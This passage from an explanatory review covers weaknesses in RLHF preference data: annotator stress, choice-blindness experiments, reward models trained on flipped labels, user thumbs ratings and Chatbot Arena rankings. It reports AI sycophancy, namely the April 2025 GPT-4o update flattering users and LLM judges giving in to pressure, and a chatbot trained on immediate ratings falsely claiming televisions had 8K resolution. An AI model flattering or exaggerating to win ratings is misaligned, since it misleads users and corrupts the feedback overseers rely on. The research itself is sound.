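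Stress could also produce errors in one direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that annotators under prolonged strain may come to favour responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. If a fraction f of the labels come from people in that state, and it raises their probability of choosing such a response by δ, then

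observed probability = usual probability + f × δ

If f is 20% and δ is 15 points, a response that would normally win 50% of comparisons wins 53%. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove the extra 3 points. In a reward model, they become a score difference of about 0.12. Training could magnify this difference, depending on the strength of the penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point. In the idealised formula that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use, a penalty strength of 0.1 would multiply the odds of the favoured response by about 3.3.

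Shared working conditions would also make the bias harder to detect. Annotators in the same office, with the same workload and the same upsetting material, may all change their judgments in the same way. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, and judgments within each group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide only about as much information as 48 independent annotators. High agreement between annotators would not rule out the bias, because the shared conditions could be causing the agreement.

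All these numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no direct evidence that stress changes preference labels, and the evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation. They therefore propose an audit in which a researcher with access to annotation records would check whether preferences drift during a session or after a run of distressing prompts, and whether many annotators change at once. Their hypothesis would be weaker if the drift disappeared after accounting for the topic, the model version and any change in instructions.

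Outsiders rarely have those records, so the audit also compares models' responses. If stress has shaped the training data, emotional validation should increase most on prompts about crisis or loneliness and hardly at all on neutral ones. This test is less direct, because a company might deliberately train its model to respond that way.

Ghafouri and colleagues do not discuss stress, and their repeated questions could miss it because an annotator who is equally stressed both times may give the same answer twice. To detect its effects, a developer would need to repeat items at different points in the workload, such as before and after a block of distressing prompts.

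### Whether filtering is fair

Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, income, politics and other characteristics explained little of the difference in people's inconsistency ratios. The filter therefore does not seem to exclude mainly one obvious demographic group, although small effects remain possible. But it does make the labels stricter, because the excluded half was more lenient about harm. A developer may have good reasons to prefer strict labels for a safety system, but that is a policy decision, and presenting it as data cleaning hides it from anyone who uses the labels.

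*PluriHarms* interprets disagreement in its data differently. It found that predictions adapted to individual annotators were more accurate than predictions of a consensus. Knowing who the annotator is should help only if people's ratings have some stable pattern, so at least part of the disagreement that a filter would remove probably reflects real differences between people.

Whether a filter is fair also depends on which of Coyne's roles the annotators have. A company can reasonably drop people who apply its policy erratically. But if the annotators exercise authority, removing the lenient half changes who gets to decide, and people can be entitled to a say even when their view on a hard question is unsettled.

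A fairer filter would judge annotators by their answers to repeated identical items, not by the spread of their ratings across different ones. It would also remove unreliable answers before removing people, since an annotator who scores greetings at random may still have firm views on medical advice. The developer could also check whether the excluded answers lean in one direction and publish the results with and without them.

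Such repeats are cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, five annotators each rate 2,000 items at $0.50 per rating, so repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. Each annotator then has 100 repeated items, well above the 15 to 20 they consider the minimum for judging one person's consistency.

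## Choices swapped without the annotator's knowledge

Repeating an item shows whether an annotator would choose the same response again. Researchers can also show annotators the response they rejected, tell them it was their choice, and see whether they object. A single-author preprint from March 2026 used this test on people comparing chatbot responses and a version of it on LLM judges. The author then flipped labels in a training set to see how wrong labels affect a reward model, and concluded that people, models and standard metrics all fail to detect how the context shapes preferences. The experiments support only part of that conclusion because none of them measures how often real annotators' labels are wrong.

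### Faces on cards

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) introduced the test using photographs. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of women's faces and asked which in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the person had chosen it.

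Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including people who said only afterwards that they had noticed raises the figure to no more than 26%. People with unlimited time to choose noticed more swaps than those with two or five seconds, but swaps between dissimilar faces were no easier to notice than swaps between similar ones.

People explained swapped choices with as much detail, emotion and confidence as ordinary ones. Some mentioned features that only the swapped-in face had, such as dark hair when the woman they had chosen was blonde. Others described the face they had picked, praising a smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman. Johansson and colleagues called the failure to notice the swap "choice blindness".

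How often people detect a swap depends on the material. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 people detected 34% of swaps between neutral faces but only 18% of swaps between sad ones, so the figures for faces cannot predict how often annotators would detect swapped text. A swap may also change what people like. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that earlier studies found people liked the swapped-in option more immediately afterwards.

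### The same trick with chatbot responses

In the preprint's RLHF version, 50 people recruited through Prolific each compared 20 pairs of short responses from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Ten of the comparisons were followed by a new page that showed a single response under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. On four of those pages, the response shown was the one the person had rejected.

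That made 200 swaps. In 18 cases (9%), participants explicitly said that the response was not the one they had chosen, and the author counts the other 91% as undetected. The reported 95% interval for the undetected share, 86.2% to 94.2%, matches the standard calculation for 200 independent trials. But each person supplied four trials, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

LLM raters, followed by a manual check, sorted the justifications by content:

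| What the justification contained | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that this was not the chosen response | 18 | 9.0% |
| Reasons that fit the response the person had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Reasons that fit the rejected response on the screen | 42 | 21.0% |
| Comments too vague to match to either response | 71 | 35.5% |

Only about a fifth of the justifications clearly supported the swapped-in response. In over a third, people gave reasons for their original choice, so they remembered at least part of what they had preferred. They may not have read the new page properly, or they may have noticed the mismatch and explained their original choice anyway. Vague comments, such as "Good response. I like it", could come from people who wanted to finish quickly.

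The materials may also have made some swaps hard to spot. Paired responses only had to differ by more than about a tenth of their characters, so some pairs could have been very similar. The justification page showed neither the other response nor the letters A and B. The author acknowledges that professional annotation screens often keep both responses in view, which would make a swap easier to notice.

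### Noticing without objecting

People may notice a swap and not mention it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested this by measuring pupil size, which increases with surprise. In their main experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer, and the program swapped eight of each person's choices. Participants looked at the swapped-in picture for five seconds before explaining why they had supposedly chosen it.

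Participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time. After the researchers revealed the trick, they picked out 84% of the swapped pairs from a sheet showing every pair, with few false alarms. Counting both kinds of report, they detected 92%. Ten people had said nothing during the experiment, yet they identified about as many swaps afterwards as everyone else. Nine of the ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Others blamed a computer error or thought they had pressed the wrong key.

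The memory test alone could overstate what people noticed at the time. Someone who knows about the trick can look at a pair, remember which picture they had to explain, and work out that they would never have chosen it. The pupil measurements are better evidence, because pupils also widened on swaps that people did not report. But a wider pupil shows only that the picture surprised the person, who may not have known why.

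Grassi and colleagues also counted an explanation as a report of the swap if it clearly referred to the original choice. Under a similar rule, up to 87 of the 200 justifications in the chatbot experiment would count as reports, and the share of undetected swaps could fall from 91% to as low as 56.5%. "Unreported" therefore describes the 91% more accurately than "undetected".

An annotator who truly missed a swap may still have made the right choice beforehand. For example, they might choose the recipe with the correct oven temperature and a minute later fail to recognise which recipe it was. The label would still be correct, because they chose before the swap. However, the experiment suggests that a justification written afterwards is weak evidence of why someone chose a response, which matters to developers who collect written reasons alongside labels.

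### LLM judges and the choices attributed to them

The author next tested 15 LLMs from 2024 and 2025, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B. Each judged 200 pairs from HH-RLHF and then received one of three follow-up messages:

- **Misattribution.** The message calmly stated that the judge had preferred the response it had rejected.
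- **Pressure.** The message stated the judge's choice correctly but called the other response much better and asked the judge to reconsider.
- **Control.** The message stated the choice correctly and applied no pressure.

Judges seldom accepted the misattribution when their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation, with rates from 0% to 34% depending on the model. Removing the reasoning and leaving only the choice raised acceptance from near zero to over 50% in the most affected cases, and the rise was statistically significant in four models. The judges nearly always gave in under explicit pressure, but the clean result comes from only 13 of the 15 because a coding error combined the pressure with misattribution for the other two.

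The author concludes that the judges detect a swap by matching text, not by monitoring their own choices. The effect of removing the reasoning fits this conclusion, but a judge that can still see its own choice may notice a false statement and accept it anyway to be agreeable, much as some of Grassi and colleagues' participants went along with the experiment.

Giving in to pressure is a separate problem, because the user describes the judge's answer correctly and the judge then changes it. When the two options are close, changing the answer may also be reasonable. Many LLM judges never receive a follow-up after their verdict, so these weaknesses matter most when judges discuss their verdicts with a user or another model.

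### Newer models under challenge

The results of later experiments on pressure are less uniform. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested 11 models, including some of the newest from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each model first judged whether the actions in 240 short stories were morally wrong. A user then stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, and the model answered again. To exclude changes that would have happened anyway, they subtracted the rate at which models changed their answers without the user's statement.

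The statement increased the share of answers that changed by 38 percentage points for GPT-5-mini and 25.5 for Claude Sonnet 5, but had no effect on Claude Opus 5. Near-universal compliance is therefore no longer typical of leading models, at least on this task. However, on ten stories where Sonnet 5's repeated answers had been fairly evenly split, the effect was almost 92 points. A model can also resist one kind of pressure but yield to another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved by only 2.9 points when the user stated an opinion, but by 15.2 when the user mildly questioned its answer without offering one.

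A model can find an argument more persuasive when told that it wrote the argument itself. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) gave seven models arguments for wrong options on multiple-choice questions the models had just answered correctly. GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4% of its correct answers when the argument was anonymous and 30.4% when the prompt said that GPT-5.1 had written it in an earlier session. Across the seven models, the attribution raised this rate by an average of 7.1 percentage points. Each model had in fact written the arguments attributed to it, but the researchers had instructed it to argue for the wrong option. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that some recent models can sometimes recognise when someone else has inserted an answer attributed to them, but they often fail to.

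Leaving a judge's reasoning in the conversation can help or hurt its later answers, depending on whether the reasoning is correct. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, tested this with Qwen3.5-27B. Including the model's correct worked answer removed most of the effect of a short note naming a wrong option. The protection was similar when the prompt attributed the same text to another participant, which supports the view that the text matters more than who is said to have written it. But when the worked answer was wrong, a short correct note fixed only 23% of the model's errors, compared with 80% when no worked answer was included. Huang and Zhang found a much smaller benefit from adding a model's own rationale to its bare verdict, which reduced the effect of the user's opinion by about 3 points on average.

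In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), models accepted an opposing answer more often when a user offered it as a follow-up than when they saw both answers together and had to choose. A developer who wants a second opinion from an LLM judge may therefore do better to start a new conversation and present both answers at once.

### What happens when labels are flipped

In the preprint's third experiment, the author took 160,800 already labelled training pairs from HH-RLHF and flipped the labels of a random 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them, so that the rejected response counted as the preferred one. The author trained reward models on each version and tested them on the same 8,552 pairs with unchanged labels. One set of models used DeBERTa, which has 86 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the other used Gemma 2, which has two billion. The author repeated the training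 from five random starting points for DeBERTa and three for Gemma.

The main measure was the average score margin:

margin = score of the preferred response − score of the rejected response

The author fitted a curve to the margins and found that they fell to half their original size at a flip rate of 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. The experiment cannot show that larger reward models tolerate more errors, because it tested only two models and they differ in design as well as size.

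Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score, fell much less. DeBERTa lost 2.5 percentage points with 20% of labels flipped and 4.5 with 30%. A developer who checked only accuracy might not notice that the margins had shrunk by more than half.

### Why the order survives

The Bradley-Terry formula shows why. If response A's true score is 1 point higher than B's, annotators choose A about 73% of the time. Suppose that a fraction s of the labels are then flipped at random. A keeps its wins that were not flipped and gains B's wins that were:

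new share for A = (1 − s) × P + s × (1 − P)

With P = 0.731 and s = 0.2, the new share is 0.8 × 0.731 + 0.2 × 0.269 = 0.639. Converting this share back into a score gives

learned difference = ln(0.639 / 0.361) = 0.57

The difference has shrunk by 43%, but A still scores higher. Any pair keeps its order as long as fewer than half of the labels are flipped, because the flips then pull every share towards 50% but not past it. The first two columns of results below come from the formula, and the last comes from the experiment.

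| Labels flipped | A true difference of 1 becomes | A true difference of 3 becomes | Accuracy lost by DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.78 | 1.83 | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 0.57 | 1.22 | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 0.37 | 0.76 | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 17.4 points |

The formula describes an ideal reward model with unlimited data. It predicts that a margin will halve at a flip rate of 25% or less, depending on the margin's size, so Gemma's 32.6% must partly reflect something else about the training. With limited data, some pairs also change order by chance. Establishing that A is better than B takes roughly three times as many labels at a flip rate of 20% as with no flips. When 30% of labels were flipped, the author found that 20.4% of test pairs changed order relative to the model trained on the original labels. Ordinary variation between training runs probably accounts for some of these changes.

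A halved margin would do little harm if every difference shrank by the same proportion, because the reward model would still pick the same best response and a developer could multiply the scores to restore their size. Lower confidence can even match the model's accuracy better. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that accuracy held up until 30% to 40% of labels were flipped. On one dataset, flipping 30% of them reduced the expected calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.183 to 0.086.

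*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports similar resilience. A reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench was 84.3% with the original labels, 80.4% when a quarter of them were random, and 75.7% when half were. Because a random label is sometimes right, the share of labels flipped is smaller than the share made random. If random labels are right half the time, making half of the labels random is equivalent to flipping a quarter of them.

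In the preprint's experiment, noise shrank the scores and also raised their correlation with response length, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% flipped. So random label errors can make a reward model more dependent on a superficial feature, even when its accuracy barely changes.

### Choosing the best of several responses

To test whether the damage reaches the final output, the author used best-of-N selection, as Bansal and colleagues did. The reward model picks the highest-scoring of N responses, and a separate "gold" score measures the quality of each pick. Selection improved the gold score by 0.335 with the original labels but by practically zero with 50% of labels flipped, although the reward model's own scores for its picks kept rising.

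Both results at 50% follow from the design. Flipping half of the labels at random removes all information about which response people preferred, so the reward model has nothing useful to learn. Its own scores still rise with N because the highest of 16 random numbers is usually higher than the highest of four. The test confirms that a reward model's own scores are a poor check on its quality, but it provides little evidence about the much lower error rates one might expect in practice. The author also notes that picking from finished responses is simpler than full RLHF, in which training keeps changing the language model to raise its scores.

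The claim that standard metrics cannot detect the damage is also too broad. In the author's analysis, a statistical test compared the verdicts of a reward model trained on clean labels with those of one trained with some labels flipped, using the same pairs. It detected the difference in 64% of comparisons at a 10% flip rate and in all of them at 20%. But a developer who suspects that the labels are bad does not have a model trained on clean labels to use in the test.

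The original labels also contained an unknown share of errors before the experiment flipped any of them. The preprint cites agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its annotators, and infers that 10% to 15% of the labels were already wrong. The share could be higher. If both groups made independent errors at the same rate and every pair had one right answer, 63% agreement would imply that each group was wrong about 25% of the time.

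### When errors gather on close pairs

The reassuring result about order depends on the errors being spread evenly. Suppose three-quarters of pairs are clear, with a true difference of 2, and the rest are close, with a true difference of 0.4. Annotators choose the better response 88% of the time on clear pairs and 60% on close ones. The table shows what an ideal reward model would learn if 20% of labels were flipped.

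| Where the flipped labels are | Clear pairs | Close pairs | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None flipped | 2.00 | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| Spread evenly | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| All on close pairs | 2.00 | −0.24 | 1.44 |

Spreading the errors halves the average margin but leaves every pair in the right order. Concentrating them on close pairs means flipping 80% of those pairs' labels, which reverses the order of a quarter of all pairs. The average margin is still higher than when the errors are spread out, so anyone using it as the main warning sign would think the dataset with concentrated errors was better. Real reward models also generalize from one pair to another, so the effects would be less cleanly separated.

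Errors that consistently favour one response also reverse close pairs more easily than lopsided ones. If annotators wrongly give some of the better response's wins to a longer but worse one, a 60–40 pair becomes even after a sixth of those wins are switched, and an 88–12 pair after about 43%. Random flips do less harm because they also turn some of the worse response's wins into wins for the better one.

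Close pairs matter in best-of-N selection because the responses come from the same model and the top candidates are often similar in quality. A reward model that misranks close pairs will pick the wrong response from the best few, even if it rejects the terrible ones.

Flipping a label does harm only if the original was right. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), training on the fifth of the data with the lowest measured preference strength made the reward model worse, and flipping those labels improved it. The researchers conclude that many of those labels had been wrong. An experiment that flips the weakest labels may therefore correct some errors while adding others.

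The swap experiment cannot show which kind of error annotators make. The 91% is the share of swaps that people didn't report, so it is not a flip rate. In the reward-model experiment, a computer program chose which labels to flip. To connect the two experiments, a researcher could ask annotators to judge the same pairs again, including some that were never swapped, and compare how often their choices change on close and clear pairs. If most changes on close pairs favoured the longer response, for example, the reward-model experiment's evenly spread errors would understate the damage. The author lists repeat testing as future work.

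## Votes and thumbs from users

Companies collect judgments from users of their products as well as from recruited raters. Users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a response, or vote for one of two chatbots on a public website. These judgments are cheap to collect and concern real requests, but each user decides when to give one and what a vote or thumb means.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

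On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. It was sycophantic, or too ready to agree and flatter, much like the LLM judges that changed their judgments under pressure from a user. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

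OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how adding a signal can do this. Suppose a frank response scores 0.5 points higher than a flattering one on the primary signal, but 1 point lower on the thumbs signal. If the thumbs have a share w of the total weight, then

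frank response's lead = (1 − w) × 0.5 − w × 1

When the weight w is 20%, the frank response scores 0.2 points higher than the flattering one. When w is 40%, it scores 0.1 points lower, so training favours flattery even though the primary signal still ranks the frank response higher. OpenAI's posts don't give the real weights.

OpenAI's posts also don't say how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs. The first post attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second says more cautiously that each change "may have played a part" and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. It also says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that OpenAI has no evidence of a broad effect. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, so those tests had not revealed the problem. To measure the thumbs' contribution, OpenAI would have to retrain the complete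 update without them and compare the two versions.

Before launch, offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared datasets, generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gives it to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. But OpenAI judges its A/B tests partly by thumbs, along with side-by-side preferences and usage. If users give more thumbs-up to flattering answers, a model trained on those ratings will also do well on a test that counts them.

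Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Their hands-on testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy, and OpenAI's launch process had no test for it. OpenAI launched the model anyway because users had reacted well, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to that process, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the A/B results look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers and said it would change how it uses feedback, giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

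### What a thumb records

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is a user's immediate, voluntary reaction to one response, given without instructions on what to judge. A thumbs-down could mean that the answer was wrong, rude, too long or unwelcome. OpenAI says the signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, since users may give one because the answer was correct or because it complimented them.

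People who react may also differ from those who don't. Suppose 1,000 users receive a frank response, another 1,000 receive a flattering one, and 800 in each group are satisfied.

| Response | Satisfied users who press thumbs-up | Dissatisfied users who press thumbs-down | Thumbs that are positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 2% of 800 = 16 | 10% of 200 = 20 | 44% |
| Flattering | 5% of 800 = 40 | 10% of 200 = 20 | 67% |

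The two responses satisfy equally many people, but the flattering one looks much better because pleased users more often bother to say so.

Users also rate some answers before they can tell how good they are. A user who asks whether to resign, for example, can rate an encouraging answer at once but won't know for months whether it was good advice.

### Feedback after the outcome is known

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested what happens when a chatbot learns from ratings that people give after seeing the consequences of its advice. Their main setting was an online shop. A customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and buys one of three products or nothing. The chatbot can see the products' features, but the customer has to ask it about them.

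A customer who rates the conversation right away has to predict whether the purchase will turn out well. That prediction depends on what the chatbot said, so the chatbot can get a higher rating by exaggerating. With hindsight feedback, the customer rates the conversation after learning whether the product meets the requirement. That information does not come from the chatbot, so exaggerating no longer raises the rating.

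The researchers scored each decision by its true utility:

- 0 if the customer buys nothing
- −1 if the product lacks the required feature
- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid

If the cheapest 8K television costs $800 and the customer buys another 8K model for $1,000, the utility is 0.8.

For training, Llama-3.1-70B played the customers and simulated the outcomes. It supplied 11,000 preference judgments for each task, which the researchers used to train smaller Llama models. As training on immediate feedback continued, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose while their true utility fell below zero. With hindsight feedback, both rose. In one example, the model trained on immediate feedback falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution, whereas the one trained on hindsight feedback said that none did.

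The researchers then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people recruited through Prolific, using ten shopping scenarios. They randomly assigned ten people per scenario to each version. Participants could ask about the feature and the price, decided whether to buy, and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again. Finally, buyers could keep or return the product, and the researchers used the returns to measure regret. Regret here has its everyday meaning, whereas in the delivery game it meant the shortfall from the best route.

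| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row is the most relevant to OpenAI's mistake. Users gave the chatbots about the same immediate ratings, although one of them led people to purchases that were worse on average than buying nothing. For that chatbot, Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation between immediate ratings and true utility (p = 0.47).

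The human participants only tested the finished chatbots, so the experiment does not show that training on real people's immediate ratings would do the same damage. A simulated customer may be easier or harder to fool than a person. The OpenAI episode involved real users' feedback but no controlled comparison, so neither case isolates the effect of thumbs ratings.

Hindsight also works unusually well in a shop, where a product either has the feature or lacks it. For emotional support or political questions, the developer would have to decide what counts as a good outcome and when to measure it. Building those decisions into a simulator adds assumptions to the feedback. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer, more complicated chains of consequences would need simulations adapted to each case.

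### How Arena turns votes into ranks

On Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena, a visitor writes a request, receives answers from two models, and can continue the conversation before voting. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes four choices: A is better, B is better, the two tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so visitors can't favor a model for its famous brand. The separate "both are bad" button also avoids some of the ambiguity of a single tie button.

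Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reported in *Chatbot Arena* that the site had gathered more than 240,000 votes and that these agreed well with expert raters' judgments. This is some evidence that unpaid visitors take the task seriously, but it doesn't show that either group can detect a plausible-sounding false claim.

Arena fits the Bradley-Terry formula to all the votes together, because a simple win rate would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. The formula is also used for reward models, but here it gives one score per model instead of one per response. If model A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, A will score above C even if A and C have never been compared. Arena then puts the scores on a scale like chess Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of the time.

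The formula in *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, represents a win by the left-hand model but does not separately represent a tie or two bad answers. Tang (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, recommends that such rating systems reconsider what a draw means and take the properties of the request into account. Two models may draw on an easy question because both answer it correctly, which is little evidence of whether they are equally capable.

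### Adjusting for length and formatting

In 2024, LMSYS wanted to know why GPT-4o-mini, a small model, ranked so high and Claude models lower than many users expected. It added terms for style to the formula:

log-odds that A wins = A's score − B's score + weight × style difference

Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. The full version has a separate style term for each of four features: the length of the answer and the numbers of headings, lists and pieces of bold text. For length, the difference is

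(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

followed by a rescaling that makes the four features comparable. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) differ by only 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33.

Length had by far the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. At that weight, if two models have equal scores after the adjustment but one gives answers that are longer by one rescaled unit, the longer answers win about 56% of the time.

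| Model | All requests: before → after | Hard requests: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

The ranks allow ties. In LMSYS's table, Llama 3.1 405B keeps the same rank across all requests and rises one place on hard ones, although LMSYS writes that it rose substantially. The models that moved a lot were the two "mini" models, which fell, and Claude 3 Opus, which rose.

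The adjustment cannot show that voters were wrong to prefer the longer answers. A step-by-step explanation is longer than a bare result and may also be better, in which case the formula can count an advantage in content as an effect of style. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and planned randomised trials. A trial could, for example, show visitors the same answer with and without its headings and lists. Arena notes the same limitation in a later adjustment for the emotional tone of answers.

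Some readers may also want style to count. A clear layout helps someone following a recipe, so the unadjusted rank can be the better guide for them. The adjusted rank is more useful to someone who will feed the answers into another program and never look at the layout.

### Llama 4 and private testing

Meta's launch of Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 showed how much a model's presentation to voters could matter. The announcement advertised an Arena score of 1417, but an "experimental chat version" had earned it. LMArena said in a statement, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was a customised model optimised for human preference. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, which show longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder (2025).

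LMArena then tested the version Meta had released to the public. AINews reports that it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two versions' results suggest that tuning a model for voters can bring a large gain, but they don't show how much of the gain came from style.

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined two million Arena comparisons involving 243 models. They found that some companies had tested many unreleased variants on the site without having to publish every score. They counted 27 private variants tested by Meta and ten by Google between January and March 2025, but none by academic laboratories. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, as the paper discloses.

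Someone who tests many variants and publishes only the highest score has two advantages over a competitor with one entry. Voters may really like that variant more than the others, and its score is also likely to include more good luck than the competitor's.

To test the effect of luck, the researchers submitted the same small Cohere model twice without telling Arena. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different variants of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. In a simulation, trying 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, although the paper's summary of the simulation reports a gain of about 100 points for ten variants.

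Singh and colleagues also objected to unequal access to data. The site showed some models far more often than others, which gave their developers more real requests to learn from. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while no model from Reka, a smaller company, exceeded 3.3%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

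### The operators' reply

Arena disputed many of these claims. It said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for. This does not contradict the counts for Meta and Google, because a policy open to everyone can still favour developers who know about it and have dozens of variants to test.

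The operators and the paper largely agree on the share of the data that open models accounted for, once the same categories are compared. The operators put the share at 40.9% and objected to a figure of 8.8%, which they attributed to the paper. The paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and another 29.7% for open-weight models, whose developers release the trained model but not everything used to make it. These add up to 38.6%, close to the operators' figure.

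The operators' argument about the identical copies was sound. The 17-point gap between the copies' scores is within the margins of error of about 20 points on each score, so it isn't evidence that the ranking is faulty. But someone allowed to keep the higher of the two scores still benefits from that error.

The dispute over the size of the gain is partly about what to count. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators argue that the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. Using real Arena data and identical variants, they found a gain of only about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. A score based on 3,000 votes has a typical error of about 6 points, so the highest of 50 such scores would be about 14 points too high on average. The margins on the Cohere copies imply a typical error nearer 11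 points, so the highest of 27 would be about 22 points too high.

The rest of the gain comes from real differences between variants. Arena's operators consider it legitimate because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is reasonable if Arena votes measure what the developer wants. But if voters also reward length or flattery, the developer may select the most ingratiating variant, and its higher score will reflect voters' real preferences rather than luck or statistical error.

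Willison found an early reply from the operators disappointing for another reason. The operators said that the site published only the score of the model a company released, so a company could choose which model to release by its score and keep the other models' results from the public.

The operators also argued that new votes after release quickly remove the effect of luck on a score. They promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, they would mark the score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. If the score also keeps 2,000 votes from the testing period, the new votes would only halve the effect of luck. Basing the published score on new votes alone would remove that effect.

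Arena's operators pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 items and uses an LLM judge. The rise to 49.9% after training on Arena data therefore does not show how human voters would have reacted.

### Changes to the scoring since 2025

In July 2025 LMArena began removing more of the repetitive requests, which discards about 10% of votes. It also began removing conversations in which users try to make a model reveal its identity. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) also describes a new weighting that reduces the influence of each comparison when similar comparisons are common. The weighting reduces the effect on scores of some models appearing more often than others, but the developers of those models still receive more data. The site later replaced tied ranks with a unique rank for each model and a range of ranks it could plausibly hold.

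According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the leaderboard still lists only models that are generally available to the public, so it leaves out the scores of unreleased variants. The site publishes its ranking code and a fraction of its data.

On 30 July 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval, which scores new models while human votes are still accumulating. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, it uses reward models built on millions of users' preferences. If those earlier voters favoured long answers, the reward models may reproduce that preference, and new votes from similar visitors would not expose it.

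Votes are also used to train models. In October 2026, Arena reported that it had used five million votes, combined with explicit scoring criteria, to train an image model that reached second place on its live leaderboard. Arena trained and tested the model on the same kind of judgment, as OpenAI did with thumbs, although the scoring criteria gave the model something besides popularity to learn from.

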